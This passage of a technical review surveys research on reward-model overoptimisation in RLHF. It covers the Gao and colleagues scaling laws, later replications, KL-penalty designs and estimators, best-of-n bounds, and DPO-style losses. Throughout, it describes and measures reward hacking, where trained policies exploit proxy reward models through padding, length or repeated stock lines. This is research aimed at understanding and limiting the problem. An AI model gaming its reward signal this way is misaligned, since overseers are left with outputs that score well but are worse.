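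The benefit of a larger reward model doesn't extend to every task. *Does RLHF Scale?* (2024) compared reward models of 9 and 32 billion parameters in PPO training. The larger one led to consistently better results on maths, science and coding tests, but the smaller one led to clearly better results on AlignBench, a Chinese benchmark of general assistance. One suggested reason is that the larger model fits more of the noise in human preference data. The 2022 labels had no such noise, because the gold model always labelled a given pair the same way.

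### More comparisons, and a possible threshold

To test the effect of data, Gao and colleagues fixed the proxy at 12 million parameters and varied the number of comparisons. With more data, the gold reward was higher and declined less, but α and β changed less smoothly than they had with proxy size.

Reward models of every size were close to useless when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, and optimising against them achieved little. Training for longer on the same data barely helped. Random guessing gives a validation loss of ln 2, or 0.693. One pass over 2,000 comparisons brought the loss to 0.686, and four passes over the same comparisons brought it to 0.684, whereas one pass over 8,000 different comparisons brought it to 0.655. Larger reward models did not need substantially less data to pass the threshold. Gao and colleagues note that this last result contradicts some of their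 other internal findings and may be an artefact of the setup.

The threshold may not be general. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the data experiment with current models. A 70-billion-parameter gold model labelled responses from a 4-billion-parameter policy, and the proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For each proxy, they found the highest gold reward that best-of-n could reach with n up to 8,192, or 8 nats of KL. This peak grew in line with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons, from 600 to 300,000. For the smallest proxy, the fit had an R² of 0.992, although plain ln M fitted almost as well, at 0.990. That fit used ten reward models evenly spaced in √(ln M), so about three of them should have had 2,000 comparisons or fewer, and a sharp threshold there would have prevented such a close fit.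 Stronger pretrained models may need fewer examples to learn what the labeller prefers.

√(ln M) grows very slowly. Increasing the number of comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises it by 40 per cent. Aouad and colleagues also link the amount of data to the KL budget it can support, but they do not refit α and β. Instead of training a policy with RL, they reweighted sampled responses by exp(r/λ), as Ziegler and colleagues had done, so their method does not show how a policy changes during training.

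*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) trained with PPO, using a gold model based on Llama 3 8B and a much smaller proxy. When the proxy learned from a smaller dataset, it was less accurate and overoptimisation began earlier in training. The smaller dataset also came from a different source, so its size may not be the only reason.

Gao and colleagues suspected that a proxy's size and data matter only because they affect its accuracy, so that two reward models with the same validation loss would be equally robust to optimisation. Their results supported this weakly, and the story-writing experiments suggest otherwise. Reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge on a fixed set of human-written stories more often than judges that answer at once, yet the latter led to a higher peak in gold Elo in seven of eight matched settings. Raychev and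 colleagues also found that a reasoning judge from partway through training, with 79.2 per cent accuracy, produced a better policy than the later version with 82.3 per cent. Their gold judge itself answers at once, so it may partly favour policies trained by similar judges. When they asked a different model to compare 80 pairs of stories from the two kinds of policy, it preferred the story from the answer-at-once side 42 times, close to an even split.

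The RL law also yields a forecast for a team that keeps collecting data as it trains. Suppose the team retrains the reward model k times along the way, and each round covers a distance of d/k. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the total gold reward is

k · (d/k) · (α − β ln(d/k)) = d(α − β ln d + β ln k).

The peak then occurs at k times the d, or k² times the KL, and its gold reward is also k times higher. In the invented example, two rounds would raise the peak from 3.1 to 6.2 standard deviations. This growth can't continue for long. Gao and colleagues did not test the formula's assumptions, and they expect it to break down when the rounds become too short.

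### A larger policy

Gao and colleagues found that gold reward peaked at almost the same KL distance for policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, although a more capable policy might be expected to exploit a reward model's errors sooner. They compared the policies using a proxy reward model with 12 million parameters, then repeated the comparison with one of 3 billion. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same for both policies. The larger policy started with better answers and gained less from optimisation. It also covered less KL distance in the same number of steps, so its peak would have come later if measured in training steps.

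Two policy sizes can't establish a trend, and later results are less regular. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) used Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. At similar KL distances, only the 2.8-billion-parameter policy was severely overoptimised, and a simple effect of scale can't explain this because it is the middle size. The learning rate also had a large effect. The 6.9-billion-parameter policy trained stably at 10⁻⁷ but became overoptimised at 10⁻⁶. The KL distance at which decline begins may therefore be specific to one training recipe, even with the reward model held fixed. Gao and colleagues had mostly used default PPO settings, and warned that other settings might give other trends.

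In the story-writing experiments, larger policies peaked earlier when the judge reasoned first. Against a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, gold Elo peaked around step 130 for the 8-billion-parameter policy and around step 320 for the 4-billion-parameter one, while the two smallest policies were still near their best when the record ended at about step 460. The 4-billion-parameter policy clearly overoptimised. Between steps 320 and 460, its rating from the judge that trained it rose from 1,808 to 1,972, while its gold rating fell from 803 to 501. These peaks don't contradict the 2022 finding outright, because the 8-billion-parameter policy's KL may just have grown faster. Checking this would take reliable KL measurements. Raychev and colleagues decline to fit a law to theirs, which had been smoothed in a way they could not fully reconstruct.

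Wang tested a related idea, that the capability gap between judge and policy determines how quickly hacking develops. In two comparisons chosen in advance, the pairing with the larger gap reached the threshold 3.5 times sooner, the opposite of what the idea predicts.

### The gold model is also a model

The gold model can rate a wrong answer above the right one, as it does on a riddle from the 2022 paper: "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10, the 12-million-parameter proxy picks the correct answer, "A sponge", which earns a gold score of 0.48. With n = 100 it picks a description of a tornado, which the proxy scores far higher than the sponge but the gold model scores at −0.34. With n = 30,000 it picks a definition of a pothole, which earns a gold score of 0.55. Gold reward on this riddle goes up, down and up again, so the smooth curves appear only in averages over many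 prompts.

In a discussion of the paper, Gao and colleagues distinguish three sources of error. A reward model is less reliable on unfamiliar responses, it captures its training data imperfectly, and the data may not reflect what people want. The synthetic setup measures only the first two, because the gold model's labels are correct by definition. They think the third plausibly accounts for most of the difficulty of giving a system the right objective. The gold model and the proxies also have the same GPT-3 architecture, so the gold model, like the labellers of 2019, may share the errors that the policy exploits. Human judges might have seen the same policies start to decline earlier.

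The same doubt applies to newer results in which no decline appears. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, as the gold judge. Policies trained against non-reasoning judges showed severe reward hacking. For policies trained against reasoning judges with 4 and 8 billion parameters, gold scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. Neither law can produce this shape if d grows steadily with training, since both curves only become flatter. The suggested explanation is that the policies had found effective strategies for earning high rewards. These could be better answers or exploits that work on both judges, and the gold score alone isn't enough to determine which.

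A gold curve, like the win rates in the 2020 sweep, doesn't show which exploit caused a fall. Gao and colleagues said in the same discussion that they had done little qualitative analysis of their policies' outputs, so the 2022 experiments give the KL distance of the peak but don't list what went wrong there. In one run with a judge that answers at once, Raychev and colleagues examined the stories from the checkpoint with the highest gold Elo and found that 94 per cent opened with the same line.

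## One long run or many penalised runs (2022 to 2026)

The 2020 curve joined the end points of separate penalised runs, whereas Gao and colleagues mostly followed the checkpoints of single unpenalised runs. A converged penalised run approximates π*, the exact optimum for its λ, but a checkpoint of an unpenalised run is an intermediate policy that depends on the optimiser, its settings and the responses the run happened to sample.

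### When the two designs agree

In one idealised case they give the same curve. Suppose each small training step multiplies every response's probability by exp(εr) and rescales, a rule called the natural gradient. After many such steps the policy is proportional to π₀ · exp(sr), where s is the sum of all the ε. This is the formula for π* with 1/λ = s, so a run with no penalty passes through every penalised optimum in turn. With a penalty, the same rule uses r − λ ln(π/π₀) in place of r, and s becomes

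s = (1 − e^(−λt)) / λ,

where t is training time, in units that make s equal to t when there is no penalty. The penalised run moves along the same curve, slows down and stops at s = 1/λ. Here the penalty is just a way of stopping early.

Ordinary gradient ascent breaks the equivalence, because a response that the policy rarely writes contributes little to the gradient and so gains probability slowly. In the four-type example, we can run exact gradient ascent on one adjustable score per type, with no penalty. Good responses start out a hundred times as common as padded ones, and they make up nearly all responses before padded ones become common. At a distance of 2.2 nats, about 99 per cent of responses are good, fewer than 0.1 per cent are padded, and true quality is 0.99. With the same reference policy, proxy reward and distance, the exact optimum has 61 per cent good and 25 per cent padded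 responses, and a true quality of 0.69. A real network follows neither rule exactly, since its responses share parameters and it learns from samples.

### Cost, correlation and unfinished runs

One long run can be saved at as many KL distances as needed, whereas a sweep over ten values of λ with five seeds each takes 50 runs. But checkpoints from one run share a seed and a history. Thirty points on a smooth curve still come from a single run, and if the policy learns an exploit early, later checkpoints inherit it. The end points of separately seeded runs give a rougher curve that includes the variation between runs, though runs that use the same reward model still share its errors.

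Penalised runs may not have converged. In the idealised case, s covers 95 per cent of the distance to its optimum in a time of about 3/λ, so halving λ doubles the time needed. Suppose every run in a sweep of the four-type example lasts until t = 10. The run with λ = 0.1 has reached s = 6.3, and 85 per cent of its responses are padded. The run with λ = 0.05 has reached s = 7.9, and 96 per cent are padded. Treating these results as optima would lead to the conclusion that padding dominates at both settings, but at the true optimum for λ = 0.05, almost all responses are degenerate.

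Something similar probably affects real sweeps. When Gao and colleagues varied the penalty, KL distance levelled off during training only at the higher values of λ, so the end point of a low-λ run is just another checkpoint.

The formula for π* gives a partial test of convergence. At the optimum, r(y) − λ ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) has the same value, λ ln Z, for every response to a given prompt, so a run has not converged if this quantity varies a lot among sampled responses. A run can pass this test and still be far from the optimum, for example if the policy has settled on padding and never sampled a degenerate response.

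### The 2022 test of the penalty

Gao and colleagues compared several values of λ using a policy and a proxy reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. A larger penalty made gold reward level off sooner, but gold reward at a given KL distance was the same whatever the penalty. They concluded that the penalty affected gold reward much as early stopping would.

At the same KL distance, however, penalised policies had higher proxy rewards than unpenalised ones, so the gap between proxy and gold was wider. This is why Gao and colleagues set λ to zero in all their other experiments. The gap was probably wider because π* has the highest proxy reward of any policy at its distance, and the penalty discourages movement that earns no reward. The policy used the nats it saved on features that raised the proxy reward but not the gold reward.

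The wider gap also limits the comparison with early stopping. If two policies have equal gold rewards but different proxy rewards, their response distributions must differ. So the experiment supports using checkpoints instead of penalised runs to find the peak in gold reward, but it doesn't show that the two designs reveal the same exploits.

Gao and colleagues warned that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, and they report no repeated runs of this comparison. They also pointed out that PPO has an implicit penalty, because each update discourages the policy from moving far from a recent version of itself. This does not cap the policy's total distance from the reference policy, but it makes that distance grow much more slowly. A PPO run with λ = 0 therefore still has some KL control. Gao and colleagues did not know why the implicit penalty seemed to cause less overoptimisation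 than the explicit one.

### Finding the peak on one path and using it on another

Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues used the two designs in sequence in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (2023). They trained GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations, using two proxy rewards. One was METEOR, which scores a reply's overlap in words and synonyms with a human-written reply. The other measured whether the two replies had the same intent, such as asking a question. The gold reward was an average of other automatic measures of text quality and diversity, so no person judged the results.

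First they ran PPO on each proxy alone, without a KL penalty and with five seeds. Gold reward rose and then fell in both cases, and they called the proxy reward at which gold reward peaked the "proxy point". They then trained new policies to stay as close as possible to the reference policy while holding each proxy reward at its proxy point. The algorithm adjusted the weight on each reward during training, raising it when the reward was below target and lowering it when above.

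These targets worked well for the new runs, which would not be expected if the peak belonged only to the unpenalised path. With targets 10 per cent lower, gold reward rose faster at first but levelled off lower down, and with targets 10 per cent higher it also ended up worse. So a peak found on unpenalised runs transferred to a different kind of run, at least when Moskovitz and colleagues located it by proxy reward instead of KL distance. The peak did depend on which rewards the policy optimised. A surface fitted through all the runs showed that the best combination of the two rewards differed from their separate peaks, and this joint point gave better targets. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* later used the same method with a learned reward model as the only proxy.

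In the same experiment, Moskovitz and colleagues took PPO with fixed reward weights that they had tuned for runs of 128,000 steps, and trained it for three times as long with three seeds. It was less stable than the constrained method. Similarly, a penalty that looks safe in a λ sweep may be safe only for the number of steps used in that sweep.

Moskovitz and colleagues used ten runs to locate the proxy points. They also tried to find the points within a single run of 256,000 steps, by periodically checking gold reward and moving the targets towards better values. This saved a lot of computation, though one of the searches stopped at a local maximum. Such a run can't also serve as a KL sweep, because gold reward influences its training.

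### Evidence that the route matters

In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues measured gold reward against KL distance for runs trained in different ways. They used the Reddit summarisation task with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia policy, a variant of GRPO and an 8-billion-parameter gold model. Some runs used a constant λ between 0.03 and 0.08. Others used reference resets, in which the current policy becomes the new reference policy every 200 steps, with λ between 0.2 and 0.4.

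At matched distances from the original policy, runs with resets had higher gold reward than runs with any constant λ. The gold model preferred their summaries to the human-written references 78 per cent of the time, compared with 62 per cent for the best constant penalty. Resets also won by 8 points with a larger Pythia policy and by 16 with a small Qwen policy, but the two methods tied with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy. Ackermann and colleagues do not report repeating these summarisation runs.

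Since k rounds of resets have the same theoretical optimum as a single run at λ/k, the benefit of resetting might come only from a penalty that weakens over time. To test this, Ackermann and colleagues kept the original reference policy and lowered the coefficient to λ/i in the i-th stretch of training. If every stretch converges, this schedule and the resets pass through the same optima. The schedule clearly beat a constant λ but did not match the resets. The penalised objective has only one optimum, so two runs that had both reached it would have the same gold reward. Either some of the runs had not converged, or their updates were not following the objective.

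Ackermann and colleagues favour an explanation based on the sharpness of the maximum the policy has found. At a sharp maximum, a small change in the policy's parameters greatly reduces the proxy reward, and they argue that the reward model is often wrong there. After each reset, the gradient first spiked, then shrank once the reward had levelled off. As it shrank, the maximum became flatter and the reward model became more accurate on the policy's own summaries. Longer stretches between resets also gave more gold reward for the same KL, which fits this explanation. The theoretical argument assumes continuous actions, which text doesn't have, so for text the explanation rests largely on these correlations.

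Ackermann and colleagues also tested the idea directly by replacing the KL penalty with gradient regularisation, which penalises the size of the gradient. The method computes the gradient, moves the parameters slightly along it, computes it again and uses the difference to steer towards flatter regions. The tests used Qwen2.5 policies on general instructions, and GPT-4.1 Nano supplied both the training preferences and the final judgements. Every run was stopped early based on its win rate during training, so the tests are a useful check on the claim that a penalty does nothing more than early stopping.

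| Policy parameters | No regularisation | KL penalty | Reference resets | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 12.8% | 16.9% | 17.4% | 18.5% |
| 1.5 billion | 21.7% | 27.6% | 27.1% | 29.2% |
| 3 billion | 44.2% | 52.8% | 49.2% | 59.2% |

If a penalty only stopped the run, the first two columns of win rates would match. Win rates are 4 to 9 points higher with the penalty, but the comparison favours it because each of its figures is the best of two to five values of λ. The comparison also leaves out KL distance, and results vary widely between training pipelines. When Ackermann and colleagues repeated the whole process at 1.5 billion parameters, including the initial fine-tuning and the reward model, the win rates with a KL penalty were 25.1, 27.6 and 38.5 per cent.

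Another result from the same paper is more dramatic but is weaker evidence on this point. A 1.5-billion-parameter policy, trained on grade-school maths against an LLM judge, started at 37.5 per cent correct on test questions and finished at 1.9 per cent without a penalty and 55.5 per cent with one. Stopping the unpenalised run sooner might have prevented much of the drop.

The results on resets don't directly contradict Gao and colleagues, who compared constant penalties with one another. Constant penalties could all lie on one curve while resets lie above it. But the results do show that, in this setting, gold reward depends on the training method as well as KL distance. They may also bear on the puzzle about PPO. PPO's implicit penalty and a penalty with reference resets both measure distance from a recent policy, and both seem to do less harm than a penalty tied to the starting point.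 None of these experiments tested whether the two effects have the same cause.

### Longer responses look farther away

The KL distance of a response is a sum over its tokens. A policy that differs from the reference policy by 0.05 nats per token is 2.5 nats away when it writes 50 tokens and 25 nats away when it writes 500. Reward models also tend to score long responses too highly. If responses get longer during a run, some of the measured increase in KL comes from length alone, and an exploit that appears late in nats may have appeared early in steps.

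Dividing KL by the number of tokens creates the opposite problem. A policy may add several nats by starting a stock closing paragraph. The reference policy would have continued that paragraph in much the same way, so the many tokens that follow add little KL and bring the average down. The policy then seems to have moved closer to the reference, even though total KL has risen. Plotting total KL, KL per token and mean length together shows both effects.

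### Estimating the distance, and penalising it

Implementations estimate KL from sampled tokens, usually with one of three formulas. Let w = π₀/π be the ratio of the reference policy's probability for a token to the trained policy's. Then

k₁ = −ln w,

k₂ = ½(ln w)²,

k₃ = w − 1 − ln w.

With tokens drawn from the trained policy, k₁ and k₃ give the correct KL on average, but k₂ does not. Individual values of k₃ usually vary less than those of k₁ and, unlike them, are never negative. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, and *SeRL* (2025), a paper on training with limited data, both print k₃ with the ratio inverted, so code that followed them literally would estimate a different quantity.

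The low variance of k₃ is less dependable far from the reference policy. Suppose the trained policy almost always writes a token that has probability e⁻⁵ under the reference policy. The distance at that token is 5 nats, but k₃ is usually about 4. The missing nat comes from very rare draws of tokens to which the trained policy gives almost no probability, for which w is enormous. If all 50 tokens of a summary at 250 nats were like this, k₃ would usually total about 200. For the horizontal axis of a long sweep, k₁ averaged over many responses is safer.

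An estimator that gives the right KL distance can still produce the wrong penalty. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) analysed the two places where training code can put the estimate. PPO implementations usually subtract it from the reward, while GRPO normally adds it to the loss and differentiates it directly. The complete gradient of the KL distance has two terms, one for each placement, so code that uses only one placement omits a term.

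| Estimator | Placement | Average gradient | Training in Shah and colleagues' runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| k₁ | Reward | Correct | Stable |
| k₁ | Loss | Zero | Unstable |
| k₃ | Reward | Biased | Collapse |
| k₃ | Loss | Biased | Stable |

The term omitted when k₁ is in the reward averages zero, so omitting it doesn't bias the gradient. But it is the only term left when k₁ is in the loss, so at any λ the run has no penalty on average, only added noise. A λ sweep with k₁ in the loss would therefore be a set of repeated unpenalised runs. Shah and colleagues trained models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on competition maths with k₁ in the loss, and found instability at two of four coefficients for one model and three of four for the other. Across their experiments, the configuration with the correct gradient gave better accuracy on maths and other subjects. Their reward was an exact answer checker,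 so these runs don't show how the placement of k₁ affects overoptimisation.

GRPO usually puts k₃ in the loss, which trains stably, but the average gradient at each token is that of KL(π₀‖π) instead of KL(π‖π₀). This is because weighting the policy's samples by w turns an average over π into an average over π₀. KL(π₀‖π) penalises the policy for abandoning what the reference policy writes, but very little for adding something new. Suppose a policy imitates the reference policy half the time and otherwise writes a particular response with a reference probability of one in a billion. KL(π‖π₀) is then 9.7 nats, but KL(π₀‖π) is only 0.7 nats. If each response were a single token, k₃ in the loss would barely penalise the exploit.

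In their comparison with resets, Ackermann and colleagues put the penalty in the loss, using the standard estimate from a public training library. If that estimate was k₃, as is normal for GRPO, their runs did not optimise the objective for which resets and a smaller λ have the same optimum, so some of the advantage of resets could come from the estimator. Repeating the comparison with k₁ in the reward would show whether it does.

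*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) proposes a hybrid that reports the value of k₃ but uses the gradient of k₂. That gradient is correct for the distance at a single token when the samples come from the current policy. With samples from an older policy it is biased, though generally less than the gradients of the other estimators. Shah and colleagues found that every configuration they studied was biased on such samples. A λ of 0.05 can therefore mean different things in two papers, so a reader needs to know the estimator, its placement and how old the samples were.

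### Choosing a design

A single long run with frequent checkpoints is better than a set of penalised runs for finding an exploit's onset. An exploit can pass its threshold within about a nat, and a grid of λ values may have no point in that range. The long run sets λ to zero, which also avoids errors in the penalty's gradient, so only the measured distance has to be right. Estimating the uncertainty in the onset requires repeating the run with new seeds, because extra checkpoints from the same run don't show how much the onset varies between runs.

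Finding the order of exploits takes more than one run, and the kind of run depends on which order researchers want. To learn which exploit training finds first, they need several long runs, since each gives only one ordering. To learn which exploit the reward model favours as the KL budget grows, they need penalised runs, with k₁ in the reward, that continue to convergence. Each starts from the reference policy, because a long run can carry its first exploit forward. If the two orders differ, the order seen in training depends on the training path as well as the reward model.

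## Best-of-n, PPO and DPO at the same KL (2022 to 2025)

Researchers can also sweep KL without reinforcement learning. Best-of-n leaves the model unchanged and picks among its responses, and DPO trains on a fixed set of preference pairs. If all three methods led to the same amount of exploitation at the same KL, a best-of-n sweep, which takes little compute, would show where exploitation starts in a PPO or DPO run.

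In the four-type example it does not. All three policies in this table are 2.2 nats from the same reference policy and can exploit the same proxy reward.

| Policy at 2.2 nats | Good | Padded | Mean proxy reward | Mean true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact optimum with a KL penalty | 61% | 25% | 1.11 | 0.69 |
| Best-of-40 | 95% | 4% | 1.03 | 0.96 |
| Gradient ascent without a penalty | 99% | under 0.1% | 0.99 | 0.99 |

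### The best-of-n formula

The formula that Stiennon and colleagues used for best-of-n has a short derivation. Let u be the share of the reference policy's responses that score below a given response. For a single draw, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. All n draws fall below u with probability uⁿ, so the best of them has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. This density is also the ratio of the response's best-of-n probability to its reference probability. The KL distance is the average logarithm of that ratio, and the average of ln u is −1/n, so

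KL = ln n + (n − 1) · E[ln u] = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

The KL formula for best-of-n gives 0.64 nats for n = 4, 1.84 for n = 16 and 5.91 for n = 1,000. Doubling n adds at most 0.69 nats.

The ratio n·uⁿ⁻¹ is at most n, so best-of-1,000 can't make any response more than 1,000 times as likely. In the four-type example, degenerate responses stay below one in a million. Best-of-n can therefore find only exploits that the reference policy already produces occasionally. To reach the 250 nats of the "dumbass policy" summaries, it would need about e²⁵¹ samples per prompt.

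### Why the formula is only an upper bound

The derivation assumes that ties and repeated responses are too rare to matter. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is, in general, an upper bound on the KL distance. In their simplest example, the reference policy writes two responses equally often, and one has a higher reward. Even if best-of-n always picked that response, its KL distance from the reference policy would be only ln 2, or 0.69 nats, whereas the formula grows without limit as n increases. The same limit applies to an LLM judge that only passes or fails responses and passes half of them, if best-of-n picks at random among those that pass.

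If no response has a reference probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ nats. With n = 1,000 and δ = one in a billion, that is 0.002 nats. The error becomes large when n is far above 1/ε, where ε is the reference probability of the top-scoring response, and then grows at least as fast as ln(nε). Long answers to open questions rarely repeat, so the formula is nearly exact for them, but it can be noticeably too high for short factual answers. Beirami and colleagues found this at an n of only about 20 when they tested a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on prompts such as "What is the capital of France?", using the response's log-probability as the reward.

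A loose formula can rise while the true distance stays the same. In the four-type example, nearly every best-of-n response is padded at both n = 10,000 and n = 60,000, so the true distance stays at 6.9 nats while the formula rises from 8.2 to 10.0. The true distance starts to increase again only when n is large enough for best-of-n sampling to find degenerate responses.

Beirami and colleagues proved a better bound for such cases. It is the average, over the responses that best-of-n picks, of

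ln( (1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ) / ε ),

where ε is now the reference probability of the picked response. It stops growing when the true distance does, but it can be about one nat too high when responses rarely repeat. They also propose a longer formula that removes this excess and never exceeds the old one. They conjecture that its average is still an upper bound. It held in tens of thousands of random numerical tests, but they have no proof.

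Published best-of-n curves that use the old formula therefore place some points at too high a KL. Best-of-n reaches a given reward with at most the KL those curves show.

### PPO spends more KL

Gao and colleagues compared best-of-n with PPO in the 2022 experiments, using the same proxy and gold reward models. PPO needed far more KL to achieve the same gain in gold reward, and its gold reward began to decline at a far higher KL. The formula can only overstate the KL of best-of-n, so correcting it would widen this difference.

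Part of the reason is that best-of-n always samples from the reference policy, so its KL grows only with the logarithm of n, while PPO starts each update from the result of the previous one. If successive updates move the policy in roughly the same direction, √KL grows in proportion to the number of updates, which would explain why KL grows quadratically in unpenalised runs.

PPO can also increase KL through changes that affect neither reward. Suppose the reference policy opens one answer in ten with "Sure", and the opening doesn't affect the reward model's score. A policy that always opens this way has moved 2.3 nats from the reference policy without gaining any reward. Such changes can arise by chance, because PPO learns from a limited sample and raises the probability of whatever the high-scoring responses in that sample have in common, including irrelevant phrases. Without a KL penalty,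 nothing in the training objective reverses these changes. Best-of-n avoids them because it keeps the reference policy's proportions among responses with the same proxy reward, so all its KL comes from favoring higher-scoring responses.

If a behaviour adds 2.3 nats to one policy's KL distance and is absent from another policy, the two distances are hard to compare. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL is a good measure of optimisation within a single method, but that researchers shouldn't use it to compare how much different methods have optimised.

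### Proxy reward as the horizontal axis

Proxy reward is an alternative scale to KL, since both methods try to raise it. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward, best-of-n and PPO looked much more alike. This agrees with results from 2020, in which human labellers rated best-of-n and PPO summaries about equally at the same average reward.

The PPO and best-of-n curves still differed. Early on, PPO needed a larger increase in proxy reward to reach the same gold reward, but its gold reward later peaked higher. The four-type example gives a larger difference. At a mean proxy reward of 1.11, true quality is 0.69 for the exact optimum and 0.92 for best-of-n, which reaches that proxy reward at an n of about 116. The optimum mixes ordinary, good and padded responses, while best-of-n has almost no ordinary responses left and so needs less padding.

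Proxy reward also has practical drawbacks as an axis. Its scale depends on the reward model, so a score of 1.11 from one may mean something quite different from 1.11 from another. It doesn't capture changes the reward model ignores, such as the habit of opening with "Sure".

Two policies with the same KL and nearly the same win rate can still differ in how often they give a particular response. In an example from Beirami and colleagues, the reference policy chooses among three responses, giving them 30, 60 and 10 per cent of the time, in rising order of reward. Best-of-4 has a KL of 0.45 nats from this policy. If each response's reward is its average percentile rank, the exact KL-penalised optimum at the same KL has almost the same win rate against the reference policy, about 72 per cent by the proxy's own ranking. But best-of-4 gives the top-scoring response 34 per cent of the time, and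 the optimum gives it 41 per cent. If that response were an exploit, a plot of win rate against KL would not show that the optimum uses it more often.

### Overoptimisation without a reward model

DPO has no separate reward model whose score researchers could plot. It uses the fact that the exact optimum satisfies r(y) = λ ln( π*(y)/π₀(y) ) + λ ln Z. Reward model training usually treats the difference between two rewards as the log-odds that a person prefers one response, and in that difference the Z terms cancel. So DPO can train the policy directly on preference pairs. For a preferred response y₊ and a rejected response y₋, the margin is

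m = λ ln( π(y₊)/π₀(y₊) ) − λ ln( π(y₋)/π₀(y₋) ),

and training minimises −ln σ(m), where σ(m) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ). The quantity λ ln(π/π₀) is the implicit reward. It changes whenever the policy does, so there is no frozen score to compare with true quality.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) says that a method overoptimises if allowing more KL makes the policy's responses worse. The paper's gold reward was the rate at which GPT-4 preferred the policy's summary of a Reddit post to the one in the dataset.

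They compared DPO with two other losses on the same margin. IPO (identity preference optimisation) minimises (m − 1)², and SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration) minimises max(0, 1 − m). Three losses, seven values of λ and Pythia policies of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters gave 63 combinations, each run once. They first fine-tuned each policy on summaries, then trained it for one pass over about 92,000 preference pairs. Each evaluation used 256 prompts, which gives a standard error of about 3 percentage points at a win rate near 50 per cent, so the overall pattern is more reliable than small differences between runs.

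Win rates rose and then fell with KL for all three losses. In runs with wider KL budgets, win rates peaked after about a quarter of the data, while KL continued to rise. A caption links the early decline to low budgets instead, so it is unclear how the decline depends on λ. A quarter of the data is about 180 updates, slightly more than the 150 updates of learning rate warmup. No run had seen any pair twice by then, so repeated examples can't explain the decline.

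IPO overoptimised less than DPO and ended at a lower KL for the same λ. A likely reason is that IPO penalises margins above 1, while DPO always rewards a larger margin. SLiC neither rewards nor penalises increases in the margin beyond 1, and it behaved much like DPO.

Policy size mattered more than it had in 2022, when Gao and colleagues found that gold reward peaked at almost the same KL for both policy sizes they tried. The 1-billion-parameter policies moved much farther in KL than the larger ones at the same λ and overoptimised almost immediately, while the 6.9-billion-parameter policy trained with IPO showed little or no decline. The results are compatible because, with these losses, the policy is also the implicit reward model. A larger policy therefore means a larger reward model, and larger reward models delayed the decline in the 2022 experiments.

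### What the reused scaling law shows

Rafailov and colleagues fitted the 2022 RL law, d(α − β ln d), where d is the square root of KL, to DPO results, with the GPT-4 win rate in place of gold reward. The law's error was half that of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in d, which is the form of the 2022 law for best-of-n, fitted about as well. These results therefore support √KL as the horizontal axis, but they don't show which of the two laws fits DPO better.

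Other training statistics, including the training loss, predicted the decline poorly. Among policies of the same size, win rate showed no clear relation to how often the implicit reward ranked a preference pair correctly. Finding the peak therefore requires a separate evaluation of quality at several checkpoints.

### Length was not the whole problem

A policy could overoptimise just by writing longer summaries. To test this, Rafailov and colleagues added a length correction to the training objective of the 2.8-billion-parameter policy. The correction changed the relation between KL and win rate, but the decline remained and may have got worse. At low KL, the corrected policy had a lower win rate than the standard one, though it did better when the comparison was adjusted for length.

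They also measured how well a response's length predicted its implicit reward. The relation was stronger for smaller policies and smaller KL budgets, which fits the idea that length is an early exploit. Length doesn't explain why quality still fell at larger KL distances with the correction.

These experiments measured only one candidate exploit, length, and Gao and colleagues compared scores without sorting responses by exploit. The results therefore can't show whether PPO, best-of-n and DPO lead to the same exploits. Answering that would require counting each exploit in the outputs of all three methods, at matched KL and again at matched proxy reward.

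### How DPO favours responses it never saw

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' log-ratios. Suppose the preferred and rejected responses each start with a probability of 10 per cent. Training could lower the preferred one to 1 per cent and the rejected one to 0.001 per cent. The difference would rise by 6.9 and the loss would fall, even though both responses had become less likely. The freed probability, almost 19 percentage points, has to go to other responses, and the loss on this pair does not determine which ones.

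Rafailov and colleagues give a simpler case. Two responses appear in the data, one labeller prefers the first and another prefers the second, and a third response never appears. DPO's loss is lowest whenever the policy changes the probabilities of the first two by the same factor. Suppose the reference policy writes each of the first two 49.5 per cent of the time and the third 1 per cent of the time. A policy that keeps these probabilities has the same loss as one that writes the third response 99 per cent of the time and the other two equally often, at a KL of 4.5 nats from the reference. PPO with a KL penalty would penalise the second policy by 4.5λ. DPO adds no penalty, because its derivation treats every policy as the KL-penalised optimum for its own implicit reward.

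In a real dataset, the preference pairs cover a tiny fraction of possible responses, so many policies can have the same loss. To see which of these policies training finds, Rafailov and colleagues used a small recurrent network that makes three choices in a row with three options each, giving 27 possible sequences. They first trained it to imitate three of these sequences, then applied DPO, IPO or SLiC to a single preference between two of the three. With λ at 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5, all three methods moved substantial probability to a few sequences outside the training data. Repeated DPO runs distributed the probability differently.

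A PPO policy moves towards an exploit because it has sampled the exploit and the reward model has scored it highly, whereas DPO can make a bad response common even if no person or model has ever scored it.

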